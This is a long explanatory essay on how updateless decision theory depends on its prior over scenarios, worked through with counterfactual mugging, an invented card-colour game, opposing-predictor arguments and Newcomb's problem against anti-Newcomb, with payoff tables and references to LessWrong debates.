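# How updateless decision theory depends on a prior over the scenarios an agent might face

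## What updateless decision theory calculates and where the prior enters

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. On the usual account, the agent starts with some probabilities, revises them based on what it observes, and then takes the action with the best expected result. Updateless decision theory (UDT) says that the agent should instead follow the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, without revising the prior based on what it has observed. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The prior is the agent's set of probabilities before it observes anything, and utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome (dollars will do for most purposes here).

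The rule has the awkward consequence that a situation the agent knows it is not in can still affect what it should do, because an agent that never updates never rules out a possibility. The size of the effect depends on the situation's prior probability. Most of the argument about this took place in posts and comments on LessWrong, the web forum where Wei Dai first set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The name came later, as the *Timeline of decision theory* notes.

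### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case for updateless decision theory is five months older than the theory. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a meeting with Omega, a stock character in these debates who predicts people reliably and never lies. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You knew nothing about this until now, you will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effect on the world. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically all branches of a quantum universe, to rule out the idea that you might collect the prize in another branch.

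An updating agent conditions on its observations and then picks the best action under the resulting probabilities. After it sees tails, it assigns heads probability zero, so it cannot get the $10,000 whatever it does. Its remaining choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses to pay.

Had someone described the game to the same agent before the toss, it would have done a different sum. A plan to refuse after tails brings in nothing on either side of the coin. A plan to pay is worth

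0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A UDT agent uses this second sum even after it has seen the coin, so it pays. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) writes that the possible universes have weights "that you never update at all", so the heads universe keeps its weight of one half after the agent learns that the coin fell tails.

Many readers find this absurd. One commenter under Nesov's post objected that Omega has already tossed the coin and you have lost, so nothing you do now can raise your chance of getting the $10,000. That is true, and Nesov himself says in the post that nothing good happens if you pay. The disagreement is over whether the agent should choose an act for its current situation or the plan it would have wanted to have when it got there.

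### The rule in symbols

The general form of the calculation is

EU(π) = Σ p(s) · U(s, π)

where the sum runs over every scenario s. A scenario is one complete way the agent's situation could be, including who predicts the agent and who pays what for which behaviour. The symbol π stands for a policy. U(s, π) is how well the agent does in scenario s if π is its policy, and p(s) is the probability of that scenario before any observation, which makes p the scenario prior. The agent works out EU for each policy open to it, takes the policy with the highest figure, and then looks up what that policy prescribes for the thing it has actually seen. The observation comes in only at the last step, to find the right line of the plan. It never changes p.

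For the mugging there are two scenarios, and two policies worth comparing.

| Scenario | p(s) | Policy: pay after tails | Policy: refuse after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Tails | 0.5 | −$100 | $0 |
| EU(π) | | +$4,950 | $0 |

An updating agent replaces p(s) with p(s given what it has seen), which here means crossing out the first row.

Dai's own presentation is rather different because he treats the agent as a computer program. The agent is a subroutine, the world is a larger program that calls it, and weights on the possible world-programs represent uncertainty about the world. Dai says the weights and the simple sum are legitimate only if how much the agent cares about events in one program does not depend on what happens in another. His version of the mugging swaps the sides of the coin and starts the agent with $100. An agent that pays ends with $5,050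 on average and one that refuses ends with $100, so the difference is still $4,950.

McAllister (2011) formalizes the idea in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. He writes the expected utility of a mapping f from inputs to outputs as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), where E is a possible history of the world-programs and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f. This agrees with the sum above whenever a scenario and a policy together determine what happens. M(f, E) is then the total prior probability of the scenarios in which f leads to E, and grouping the terms by scenario gives that sum. If chance also affects what happens within a scenario, U(s, π) is an average over the possible outcomes.

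McAllister also describes a fix Dai made to the theory. In the first version, UDT1, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received, while in the second, UDT1.1, it chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, illustrates why this matters. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and asks it to choose $10 or $20. A simulation determines what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and if the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. A UDT1 agent that expects its counterpart to say $10 will also say $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares complete plans and chooses "$20 on both sides" because it pays the most. The formula with π is the UDT1.1 rule, and from here on "UDT" refers to UDT1.1.

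### When the unobserved scenarios drop out

Under UDT, remote possibilities mostly do not affect an agent's choice. Suppose an agent is deciding what to do on seeing some observation x, with the rest of its plan already settled. Suppose also that its response to x affects neither which scenarios it sees x in nor the payoffs in the scenarios where it does not see x. Those other scenarios then add the same amount to the total of every option, so they cancel out. The agent is left comparing sums of payoffs over the scenarios in which it sees x, weighted by their prior probabilities. An updating agent would divide all those weights by the overall probability of x, but this rescales every option equally and leaves their order unchanged, so both agents choose the same action.

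Dai notes that the agent can ignore the programs its output does not affect, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others. He illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent has to state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities. The agent in effect learns from the draws without changing its prior, because its policy already specifies what to answer after each sequence of draws.

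In counterfactual mugging, the cancellation fails. The agent never hears a request for money in the heads scenario, yet whether it receives $10,000 or nothing there depends on what it would do after hearing one. This is cross-scenario dependence, in which the payoff in one scenario depends on what the agent would do after an observation it does not make there. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) identified this dependence as one reason ordinary Bayesian decision-making fails. His decision trees contain points at which a mechanical mind-reader responds to the player's strategy for some state of information, whether or not the player ever reaches that state.

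When a term doesn't cancel, its weight can affect the verdict. Let the probability of heads be h instead of one half. Paying is better than refusing when h × $10,000 exceeds (1 − h) × $100, which happens when h is above 1/101, or just under 1%. A fair coin is far above that threshold. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, then paying is better only when q is above 50.5%. The verdict in the standard case is therefore robust to errors about the coin or Omega's accuracy. Both probabilities, though, assume a scenario in which Omega makes its offer.

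### Why choose the policy in advance

The main argument for UDT, as stated in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), is that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but an agent that conditions cannot always act as if it were selecting policies. "After each observation, do whatever an updating agent would do" is a policy, so it is among those from which the UDT agent chooses the best. Measured by the prior, the UDT agent therefore never does worse than the updating agent, and in cases like the mugging it does better. Soares and Fallenstein add that the two methods often coincide, since conditioning is usually the best policy.

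Their main illustration is a blackmail case. A researcher who can perfectly predict a wealthy trading agent has written a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent sends the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure of being paid. An agent that decides after the release compares losing $100 million with losing at least $150 million, and pays. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus. An agent with a policy of refusing never receives the threat. Unlike in the mugging, the better policy prevents the bad observation and leaves the agent with no regrets. Refusing here is therefore easier to accept than paying in the mugging, and a reader who agrees with the refusal may still balk at handing $100 to Omega.

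Nesov points out that someone who heard of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they refused to pay Omega. After tails, even an updating agent would then pay, since $100 is less than $1,000. Omega gives no warning, so the agent has no chance to sign, but a UDT agent behaves as though it had. The LessWrong entry calls the updating agent dynamically inconsistent because it would want to commit beforehand to an act that it will reject when the time comes. The entry adds that agents who count only what their choice causes would accept the commitment before Omega scans them for its prediction but refuse it afterwards, even if they hadn't yet seen the coin.

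*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent has to both evaluate decision rules instead of single decisions and stop conditioning on what it has seen. In the mugging, an agent that compares entire policies but has already given tails probability 1 finds that paying scores −$100 and refusing scores $0, so it refuses, as before. To reach a different answer, it has to evaluate the policies with its unconditioned prior.

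Not everyone accepts that a choice is rational because it scores better beforehand. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of UDT, argues that when a predictor rewards irrational people, they will end up richer, but their wealth is no evidence that they reasoned well. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, doubts that choices need to be consistent over time. On the view he favours, you at different moments are no more a single decision-maker than you and somebody else are, so you have no automatic reason to follow a plan that looked good to your earlier self. These objections have some force, because the imitation argument scores both agents by the prior, and an agent already facing Omega may well ask why it should still care about that score. But they are reasons not to adopt UDT, and someone who does adopt it faces the separate difficulty of choosing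 which prior to use.

### Where the two-line prior came from

The prior in the table has two rows, and Omega appears in both. But p is supposed to be the agent's probabilities before any observation, and meeting Omega is an observation. In Nesov's story, the agent learns about the game and the result of the coin toss at the same time. The $4,950 calculation conditions on the game but not on the result.

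A commenter under Nesov's post posed this as a dilemma. If the agent goes back to what it believed before it knew whom it would meet, the sum should also include predictors offering other deals, including one that might reward refusal. If the agent keeps what it now knows, it should keep all of it, including that the coin landed tails, and then paying Omega only loses money. Another commenter had argued earlier that the problem stipulates Omega's existence, so nobody has to estimate its probability. People usually read thought experiments this way. Nesov's post is a local description, meaning that it describes only the present situation and its rules and gives no probabilities for other kinds of situation.

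UDT's proponents did not agree on which prior the theory should use. Dai suggested that a fully general version should range over all mathematical structures. A more common choice was the universal prior, which covers all computable worlds and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. In the discussion under his 2010 post, cousin_it denied that the universal prior is part of UDT proper. He wrote that the theory can run on any prior, and that for toy problems one uses "small specialized priors". Nesov answered that those toy problems contain no priors at all, only a definition of the utility in question. JGWeissman thought that people give heads and tails equal weight because they see no reason for the universal prior to favour either, which means they are guessing at that prior rather than calculating it.

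Even if the guess is sound, it sets only the relative probability of heads and tails in worlds where Omega makes this offer. It doesn't set the probability of those worlds relative to all the others in which the agent's readiness to pay might benefit or harm it. The $4,950 figure is calculated as if "Omega exists, and its coin is fair" were the whole prior. An agent that never updates would need some justification for starting from that prior.

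## An Omega that asks the agent to name a colour

Counterfactual mugging makes UDT look less dependent on its prior than it is, because paying is the better policy at almost any plausible probability of heads. A simpler game, with coloured cards and smaller sums, shows the dependence more clearly. The agent has an easy task with a known reward, yet under UDT it may have to give the wrong answer because of a situation it can see it is not in. The objection, in its simplest form, is that someone who knew everything about the task still couldn't say what a UDT agent would do. This objection fails for some decisions, and it is easiest to start with one of those.

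### Two buttons and a sign

An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, despite the name. A commenter on LessWrong illustrated this with an agent that is about to find a red button and a green button with a truthful sign beside them. The agent's prior assigns 75% probability to the sign offering $5 for pressing red and 25% to it offering $5 for pressing green. The agent has four possible policies.

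| Policy | Red sign (75%) | Green sign (25%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the colour on the sign | $5 | $5 | $5.00 |
| Always press red | $5 | $0 | $3.75 |
| Always press green | $0 | $5 | $1.25 |
| Press the other colour | $0 | $0 | $0.00 |

A policy can give a different action for each sign, and the best policy is to press the button that matches the sign. When the agent sees the green sign, it presses green, just as an updating agent would. If it had to pick one button for all occasions, it would pick red.

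The agent makes this choice without changing its prior. As the commenter explains, it still treats the worlds with a red sign as three times as important as the worlds with a green one. But its action on seeing a green sign has no influence on the red-sign worlds, so the 75/25 split doesn't affect the choice. Even at 99/1, always pressing red is worth $4.95, while following the sign is worth $5.

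### A red card and a blue card

The following game is an example invented for this report. Omega holds up a card and asks the agent to name its colour. There are two scenarios.

In scenario M (for "match"), the card is red, and Omega pays $10 if the agent says "red" and nothing if it says "blue". In scenario C (for "contrary"), the card is blue, and Omega pays $30 if it predicts that the agent would have said "blue" about a red card. The agent's actual answer about the blue card does not affect the payment.

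The agent sees a red card, so it knows it is in M. An updating agent assigns C probability zero and says "red", because that gets it $10 rather than nothing.

A UDT agent compares policies. The policy of saying "red" to a red card earns $10 in M and nothing in C. The policy of saying "blue" to a red card earns nothing in M and $30 in C. What the agent would say to a blue card makes no difference in either scenario, so that part of the plan can be anything. The agent says "red" only if

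10 · p(M) > 30 · p(C).

If M and C are the only scenarios, p(C) is 1 − p(M), and the two sides are equal when p(M) is 0.75.

| p(M) | p(C) | Say "red" to a red card | Say "blue" to a red card | UDT agent says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | $8.00 | $6.00 | "red" |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | $7.50 | $7.50 | either |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | $6.00 | $12.00 | "blue" |

At p(M) = 0.6, the agent sees a red card, says "blue" and gets nothing, as it knew beforehand it would. Given the same observations at p(M) = 0.8, it says "red" and collects $10.

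M is a plain offer of $10 for reading a colour correctly. It involves no prediction, and the predictor matters only in the scenario that the agent has ruled out. The same problem could therefore arise in any ordinary choice, since the prior could include a scenario like C. "Omega shows you a red card and pays $10 if you say 'red'" is a complete description of M, but you can't tell from it whether the prior includes such a scenario.

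A defender of UDT can still make a case for saying "blue" at 0.6. Take a hundred agents with the same policy, sixty in M and forty in C. If they would all say "red" to a red card, they earn a total of $600, all of it in M, whereas if they would all say "blue", they earn $1,200, all of it in C. Someone choosing a policy for the whole group would therefore choose "blue", as would an agent choosing for itself before seeing its card. An agent in M that earns nothing by saying "blue" may not find this consoling, and people make the same complaint about paying Omega after tails.

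In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil offers a way to make such cases feel less strange. He argues that someone who sees no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions identically can treat a mind-reader's prediction as another move by the player, made with the same information. In the card game, this replaces the prediction in C with a rehearsal in which the agent looks at a red card and answers. An agent that sees red then can't tell whether it is in M or in the rehearsal. The agent sees red once in each scenario, so the odds of M to C are still p(M) to p(C), and even an updating agent would now compare 10 · p(M) with 30 · p(C).

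This removes much of the oddity, but only for readers who accept the premise. Omega might predict the answer without a rehearsal, in which case an agent that sees a red card really is in M. The replacement also still needs a prior, because an agent that thinks it may be in a rehearsal has to assign a probability to that, which requires p(M) and p(C).

### Which decisions can be made separately

The buttons and the cards differ in one respect, and it is possible to say exactly what it is. Let x(s) be what the agent observes in scenario s. Suppose that the agent's policy has no effect on x(s), and suppose that the payoff in s depends only on what the agent does on seeing x(s). The second assumption means that

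U(s, π) = u(s, π(x(s))),

where π(x(s)) is the action that the policy gives for that observation and u is the payoff from taking that action in s. Sorting the scenarios by what the agent sees in them turns the formula for expected utility into

EU(π) = Σₓ [ Σ p(s) · u(s, π(x)) ],

where the inner sum runs over the scenarios in which the agent sees x. Each bracket contains one line of the plan, π(x), and no line appears in two brackets. The agent can therefore get the highest total by making each bracket as large as possible on its own.

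Dividing a bracket by the total prior probability of seeing x gives the updating agent's expected utility. This doesn't change the order of the actions, so the two agents have the same best actions after any observation with a prior probability above zero. UDT and updating therefore agree under the separation condition, which requires that there is no cross-scenario dependence and that observations don't depend on the policy.

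The button example meets the condition. The bracket for the green sign contains only the 25% of worlds with a green sign, so the other 75% can't affect the choice. The card game does not meet it. C belongs in the bracket for a blue card, but its payoff depends on the plan's line for a red card, so the sum doesn't divide into independent parts.

AlephNeil states a related condition for games with several moves. If only the player and chance make moves, and the player doesn't forget anything, then ordinary updating works, and the player can solve the game backwards from the end. He says that if utility is also a sum of amounts earned at each move, every state of information becomes a separate problem. But the problems separate fully only if earlier moves don't change what the player will face afterwards, because a move that earns nothing now may lead to better options later. Working backwards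 handles the other cases. Neither method covers a mind-reader that responds to a part of the plan the player may never use.

The assumption about observations can also fail, as in a colour-guessing game from another LessWrong thread. The right colour is red or green, and the agent lives only if it names the right one. Omega first works out what the agent would answer if it heard the words "you're wrong". Omega says the words if that answer would be wrong and stays silent if it would be right. One commenter wrote the game as a program and concluded that UDT would name the same colour whether or not Omega speaks.

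The agent does best to pick one colour and stick to it, even after a truthful Omega has told it that the answer is wrong. Suppose the agent would say "red" whether or not Omega speaks. If red is right, Omega keeps quiet and the agent lives. If green is right, Omega says "you're wrong", and the agent says "red" anyway and dies. Now suppose the agent would say "red" if Omega speaks and "green" if Omega keeps quiet. If red is right, Omega keeps quiet, and the agent says "green" and dies. If green is right, Omega speaks, and the agent says "red" and dies. Saying "green" if Omega speaks and "red" if Omega keeps quiet fails for the same reason.

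If the prior gives even odds, the agent can stick to either colour. If it gives red 70%, the agent should always say "red", even in the scenario where this policy has led Omega to announce the mistake. The weights matter here because the policy affects what the agent observes.

The separation condition can fail without causing a disagreement. If Omega had paid the $30 in C for "red" instead of "blue", the payoff would still have depended on an unseen red card, but "red" would have been the better answer in both scenarios. The weight of C would have changed how much the policy was worth, but not the choice. Cross-scenario dependence allows the prior to affect the choice, but whether it does depends on the probabilities and the sums at stake.

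### How much weight an excluded scenario needs

In the card game, dividing both sides of the inequality by 10 · p(C) gives

p(M) / p(C) > 3.

The agent says "red" if M is more than three times as probable as C, however probable each of them is. Suppose that 99% of the prior goes to worlds in which Omega never appears, 0.8% to M and 0.2% to C. The worlds without Omega add the same amount to the value of both policies. M and C together add 8 cents to the value of saying "red" and 6 cents to the value of saying "blue", so the agent says "red", as it did when M had a probability of 80% and C had 20%.

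The same holds however many scenarios there are. Take two actions, a and b, that the agent might choose after seeing x, and hold the rest of its plan fixed. Its preference depends on the sign of

Σ p(s) · [U(s, a) − U(s, b)],

where U(s, a) is now short for the payoff in s under the plan that gives a after x. Scenarios in which the choice makes no difference contribute zero. Multiplying all the remaining probabilities by the same number leaves the sign alone, so only their ratios matter.

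This makes the agent's task easier, since it doesn't have to estimate its chance of meeting Omega at all. But it also means that the objection can't be answered just by saying that scenarios like C are far-fetched. C may well be far-fetched, but so is Omega offering $10 for reading a card, and C can be ignored only if it is improbable compared with that offer. A LessWrong commenter made the general point that the less probable a decision problem is, the more likely it is that a contrary effect from elsewhere in the prior will matter.

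A larger prize can make up for a lower probability. If C is a million times less probable than M, a prize of more than $10 million in C is enough to make the agent call a red card blue, even if it never sees any trace of that prize.

The same commenter thought that a suitable prior could make UDT recommend almost anything. A simple construction supports this for choices with finite stakes. For any observation and any action the agent could take after it, one can add a scenario to the prior without changing the original situation. In the added scenario, the agent sees something else, and Omega pays a prize if the agent would have taken that action after the original observation. UDT requires the action if the prize multiplied by its probability exceeds the total loss from the action in the other scenarios, each weighted by its probability.

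Updating agents face such worries too. In the discussion under *in defense of open minded udt*, an essay on a variant of the theory, the worry was that a UDT agent with a broad prior will "obey random imperatives from imaginary Gods". A commenter asked whether this was special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might start out nearly sure that a God who never intervenes in the world will reward people after death for not eating apples, and it would then never eat one. The commenter asked why a reasonable prior wouldn't solve the problem in both cases.

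*In defense of open minded udt* agrees that this is an important point, but replies that UDT "has it significantly worse", because it has its own difficulty on top of the one about apples. The separation condition helps show why that is right. Nothing the Bayesian will see before it dies rules out the God who dislikes apple-eating. The card game could have a similar scenario, in which the card is red and a hidden rule pays $30 for saying "blue". An updating agent and a UDT agent would both have to give that scenario some weight. But the card is blue in C, so the updating agent can dismiss C when it sees a red card, while the UDT agent can't.

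Any prior that makes M more than three times as probable as C produces the answer "red". But appealing to reasonable priors leaves open what makes such a prior reasonable, and the agent can't settle that by looking at the card again.

### Scenarios that pull the other way

A popular reply is that scenarios like C do no harm because they come in opposing pairs. For every predictor that rewards saying "blue" to a red card, one can imagine another that rewards saying "red". If the pairs cancel out, the agent can ignore them all.

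To test this, add a scenario D. The card is blue, as in C, but Omega pays $30 to an agent that would have said "red" to a red card. The policy of saying "red" is now worth 10 · p(M) + 30 · p(D), and the policy of saying "blue" is still worth 30 · p(C). The agent says "red" only if

10 · p(M) > 30 · [p(C) − p(D)].

If the prizes are equal, C and D cancel exactly if and only if p(C) = p(D). If the prizes differ, probability times prize has to be the same for both. The agent can still give the right answer when the match is imperfect, provided that p(C) exceeds p(D) by less than a third of p(M), so it can tolerate a larger error when M is more probable.

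| p(M) | p(C) | p(D) | Say "red" | Say "blue" | UDT agent says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | $14.00 | $12.00 | "red" |
| 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 | $13.40 | $12.60 | "red" |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | $12.50 | $13.50 | "blue" |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | $14.60 | $15.00 | "blue" |

In the last row, C and D differ by only two percentage points, and many people would call them equally likely. But M is so improbable there that this small difference still determines the choice.

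So the reply needs a reason to think the two probabilities are equal, or at least close enough. One LessWrong commenter, writing about predictors that reward behaviour in situations the agent hasn't met, argued that for every rational agent who does well with such a predictor there is one who does badly with its opposite. This is true of the payoffs, and D is an example, but it doesn't show that the opposite predictor is equally probable. One can write down an opposite for any scenario, including scenarios far more probable than their opposites.

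Another commenter suggested that the incentives of unspecified predictors are "all over the place", so that they almost certainly cancel, apparently because many random pushes average out. The net push does become small compared with the sum of all the pushes, but the agent has to compare it with the incentive from M. Suppose there are 10,000 scenarios like C and D, each as probable as M and with a prize of $30, and a separate coin toss settles which answer each one rewards. The typical surplus for one answer is about the square root of 10,000, or 100 scenarios. That gives a net push of around 3,000 · p(M) in one direction, against a local reward of 10 · p(M). Adding more such scenarios makes the typical net push larger.

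A more promising argument relies on symmetry. C and D have the same rule except for one word, so an agent with no other information might as well treat them alike. The universal prior seems to support this, since the program for D is the program for C with "red" in place of "blue" and should be about as long. One LessWrong user argued that such predictors must balance out under the universal prior. He and the commenter he was trying to persuade continued by email, but neither changed the other's mind.

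The symmetry between C and D may not hold, because the length of a program depends on the language, and a language may have a shorter code for one colour than for the other. One extra bit halves a program's weight. If D is half as probable as C for that reason, the agent says "red" only when M is more than one and a half times as probable as C. Once M is included, C and D also differ by more than a word, because D rewards an agent that would read a red card correctly and C rewards one that would misread it. Somebody could plausibly want to reward accurate reading. If that makes D more probable than C, the agent says "red" whatever the value of p(M), which is the answer most people want. But the argument then relies on the prior favouring D, and no longer on C and D cancelling.

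If every excluded scenario were cancelled by an equally probable opposite with the same stakes, all the terms from outside the agent's present situation would add up to zero, and UDT would recommend whatever an updating agent does. That includes refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the $10,000 after heads is a payment from a scenario that the agent has ruled out. The commenter who thought that unspecified predictors cancel was aware of this, and said that the real problem is to keep Omega in the calculation at all, instead of discarding it as one more arbitrary predictor.

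A defender of UDT who wants to dismiss C and still pay Omega has to claim that some of these scenarios are more probable than their opposites. One reply in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* makes this claim. It argues that people normally specify the agent's prior as part of the thought experiment, while a real agent would presumably use something broad like the universal prior, and would pay a mugger because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Anyone who relies on this reasoning has to defend the unequal weights separately for each kind of predictor.

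## Newcomb's problem and its reverse

Newcomb's problem, which has the best-known predictor in decision theory, also has an opposite. In Newcomb's problem, Omega puts two boxes in front of the agent. A small clear box contains $1,000, and a large opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the large box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Omega has already filled the boxes, and it put the million in the large box only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

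Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should compare its options only by what they cause. The agent's choice can't change what Omega has already put in the boxes, so taking both brings $1,000 more than taking only the large box, whatever the large box contains. A CDT agent therefore two-boxes. Omega foresees this and leaves the large box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A UDT agent compares policies. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so it one-boxes, at least if no other scenario in its prior depends on what it does here.

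This disagreement doesn't depend on updating. Omega predicts the agent's response to the same offer the agent sees, so Newcomb's problem on its own meets the separation condition. An "updating one-boxer" updates on everything it sees but treats Omega's prediction as depending on its choice. Like the UDT agent, it takes only the large box. The two agents can choose differently only when the prior also contains a reverse game.

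### A reward for taking both boxes

The reverse game came up in the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a 2014 LessWrong post by So8res. One commenter asked for a case in which an agent that fully understands its situation would do better with CDT than with UDT. Another suggested a universe that pays agents $1,000 simply for using CDT. The first accepted this, but asked about a universe that can predict choices without knowing which algorithm produces them. The answer was the deal "Have $1000 if you would have two-boxed in Newcomb's problem." Somebody replied that the best policy would depend on how probable this deal is relative to Newcomb's problem.

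On those terms, a UDT agent will one-box in Newcomb's problem unless the deal is about a thousand times as probable as Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability of Newcomb's problem, given that the agent faces one of the two games. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is worth $1,000,000 · p. Two-boxing is worth $1,000, because it earns that amount in either game. One-boxing is therefore better whenever p is above 0.001.

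The threshold is much higher if the reverse game has equally large stakes. In anti-Newcomb, Omega presents the same two boxes, but it puts $1,000,000 in the large one only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent knows which game it is playing. Its choice in anti-Newcomb doesn't affect what the boxes contain, so it may as well take both there. The agent then only has to decide how to respond to Newcomb's problem.

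| Response to Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in anti-Newcomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing gains $999,000 in Newcomb's problem and costs $1,000,000 in anti-Newcomb. It is the better policy only if

999,000 · p > 1,000,000 · (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. As with the cards, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so it makes no difference how rarely anyone meets either Omega.

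If a fair coin decides which game the agent plays, p is 0.5, and two-boxing has an expected payoff of $501,000, compared with $500,500 for one-boxing. A UDT agent with that prior therefore takes both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb's problem and gets $1,000. The updating one-boxer would get $1,000,000, because it rules out anti-Newcomb once it sees that it is playing Newcomb's problem.

A later LessWrong post, *Newcomb II*, defends CDT with a reverse game, told as a short story about an Omega that has grown bored with the classic problem. In the comments, its author gives a simpler version in which Omega offers $1,000,000 to anyone who would have two-boxed in Newcomb's problem and threatens to kill the families of those who would have one-boxed. The threat raises the threshold, which would otherwise again be 0.50025 because the boxes in anti-Newcomb only add $1,000 to the payoff of each policy.

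The post argues that a reward for the opposite commitment is "equally plausible a priori", so people should two-box by default until they hear of an actual Omega playing the classic game. If "equally plausible" means that p is exactly 0.5, two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, but only by $500 in half a million. Raising p by a fortieth of a percentage point would cancel that advantage, and nobody judges plausibility that precisely. The post also suggests that CDT is more likely to be rewarded than UDT, because doing what you expect to raise your utility most will tend to raise it. That is true of ordinary choices, but UDT agents make the same ones, so it gives no reason to expect that more Omegas reward two-boxing than one-boxing.

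### The prior as a burden

The most direct argument about this dependence is in the comments on *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*. It began when a commenter complained that a UDT agent's strategy depends on its prior as well as its posterior, meaning its probabilities after observation. The commenter had no idea how anyone would determine priors for Newcomb and anti-Newcomb in practice. The complaint describes UDT correctly. An agent that knows it is in Newcomb's problem gives that game a posterior probability of one whether its prior p was 0.4 or 0.6, but UDT has it take both boxes if p was 0.4 and one box if p was 0.6.

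Another commenter answered that CDT has the same problem and "sweeps the problem under the rug". On this view, when a CDT agent has to choose, it behaves as if its prior were a delta function, a distribution with all its weight on a single point. The prior still affects how well the agent does on average, even though the agent never looks at it.

| p | CDT agent | Updating one-boxer | UDT agent that knows p |
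|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $601,000 | $400,600 | $601,000 |
| 0.6 | $401,000 | $600,400 | $600,400 |

However, the delta function doesn't explain why a CDT agent two-boxes. An agent can put all its probability on Newcomb's problem and still one-box, as the updating one-boxer does. CDT agents two-box because they also treat the contents of the boxes as settled. The reply's point applies to every agent that updates, since all of them ignore games they have excluded.

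The critic of UDT saw this as an advantage, because a CDT agent can act on what the universe is actually like without considering every way it might have been. The critic thought it "basically impossible" to work out what the universal prior implies, so being able to ignore whatever one has ruled out is "a big deal". This is a good argument that CDT is easier to use. It doesn't show that CDT agents choose better, since at p = 0.6 they earn $199,400 less on average than a UDT agent that knows p. But a UDT agent with a bad estimate of p can lose about as much. If p is 0.4 and the agent believes it is 0.6, it one-boxes and averages $400,600, which is $200,400 less than it would have averaged by following CDT.

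A CDT agent can earn the million in Newcomb's problem only by rewriting its own code before Omega makes a prediction. The reply about delta functions noted that an agent can do this if it knows the frequencies of the two games, though it may never get the chance. Another commenter said that a self-modifying CDT agent would commit itself to one-boxing only on evidence that games rewarding the commitment will be more frequent than games punishing it, which roughly means evidence that p exceeds 0.50025. The self-modifying agent can at least use everything it has learned so far to judge this, whereas a UDT agent needs the probability before any observation.

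The critic also invented a theory to mock the appeal to optimality. "Anthropic Decision Theory" is whichever theory maximizes, on a given prior, the expected lifetime utility of all the agents that use it. No theory can do better by that measure, but the critic had "absolutely no idea" what this one would recommend in any situation. UDT is easier to apply, because once somebody supplies p, the recommendation takes a line of arithmetic. Still, the critic has a fair point that a proof of optimality relative to a prior is little help to an agent that can't work out what the prior implies.

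Supporters of UDT made a more practical suggestion when one participant objected that a UDT agent can't even settle its response to Newcomb's problem separately from its response to counterfactual mugging, because some being might reward a particular combination of the two. They replied that agents have to approximate anyway, and can neglect such beings because they are significantly rarer than the two problems themselves. Their claim at least concerns the right quantity, the ratio of probabilities. It seems plausible for a being that wants an elaborate combination of responses. It is harder to believe of anti-Newcomb, which is Newcomb's problem with the condition for the prize reversed, and they gave no argument that would cover that case.

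### Giving the stated problem probability one

Someone in the same discussion asked why UDT should lose anti-Newcomb. They argued that if the agent knows anti-Newcomb is much more likely, it will two-box in Newcomb's problem and do as well as a CDT agent. If Newcomb's problem is more common, it will one-box and do better. The critic replied that it is "nonsensical" to ask what UDT does in a situation without specifying the prior, and asked what "losing" a game could then mean.

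"Nonsensical" is too strong in general, since where the separation condition holds, nobody needs to specify the prior for excluded scenarios. But the critic is right about Newcomb's problem when anti-Newcomb is also possible, because two UDT agents can face identical boxes, know the same facts about them and act differently.

The proposed way out was to assume, by convention, that when we ask what a decision theory does in situation X, all agents start with a prior that gives X probability one, written P(X) = 1. With P(Newcomb) = 1, a UDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. With P(anti-Newcomb) = 1, it is sure that Newcomb's problem never happens, so being disposed to two-box there doesn't lower its expected payoff, and it collects $1,001,000. Under this convention, UDT does as well as possible in both games.

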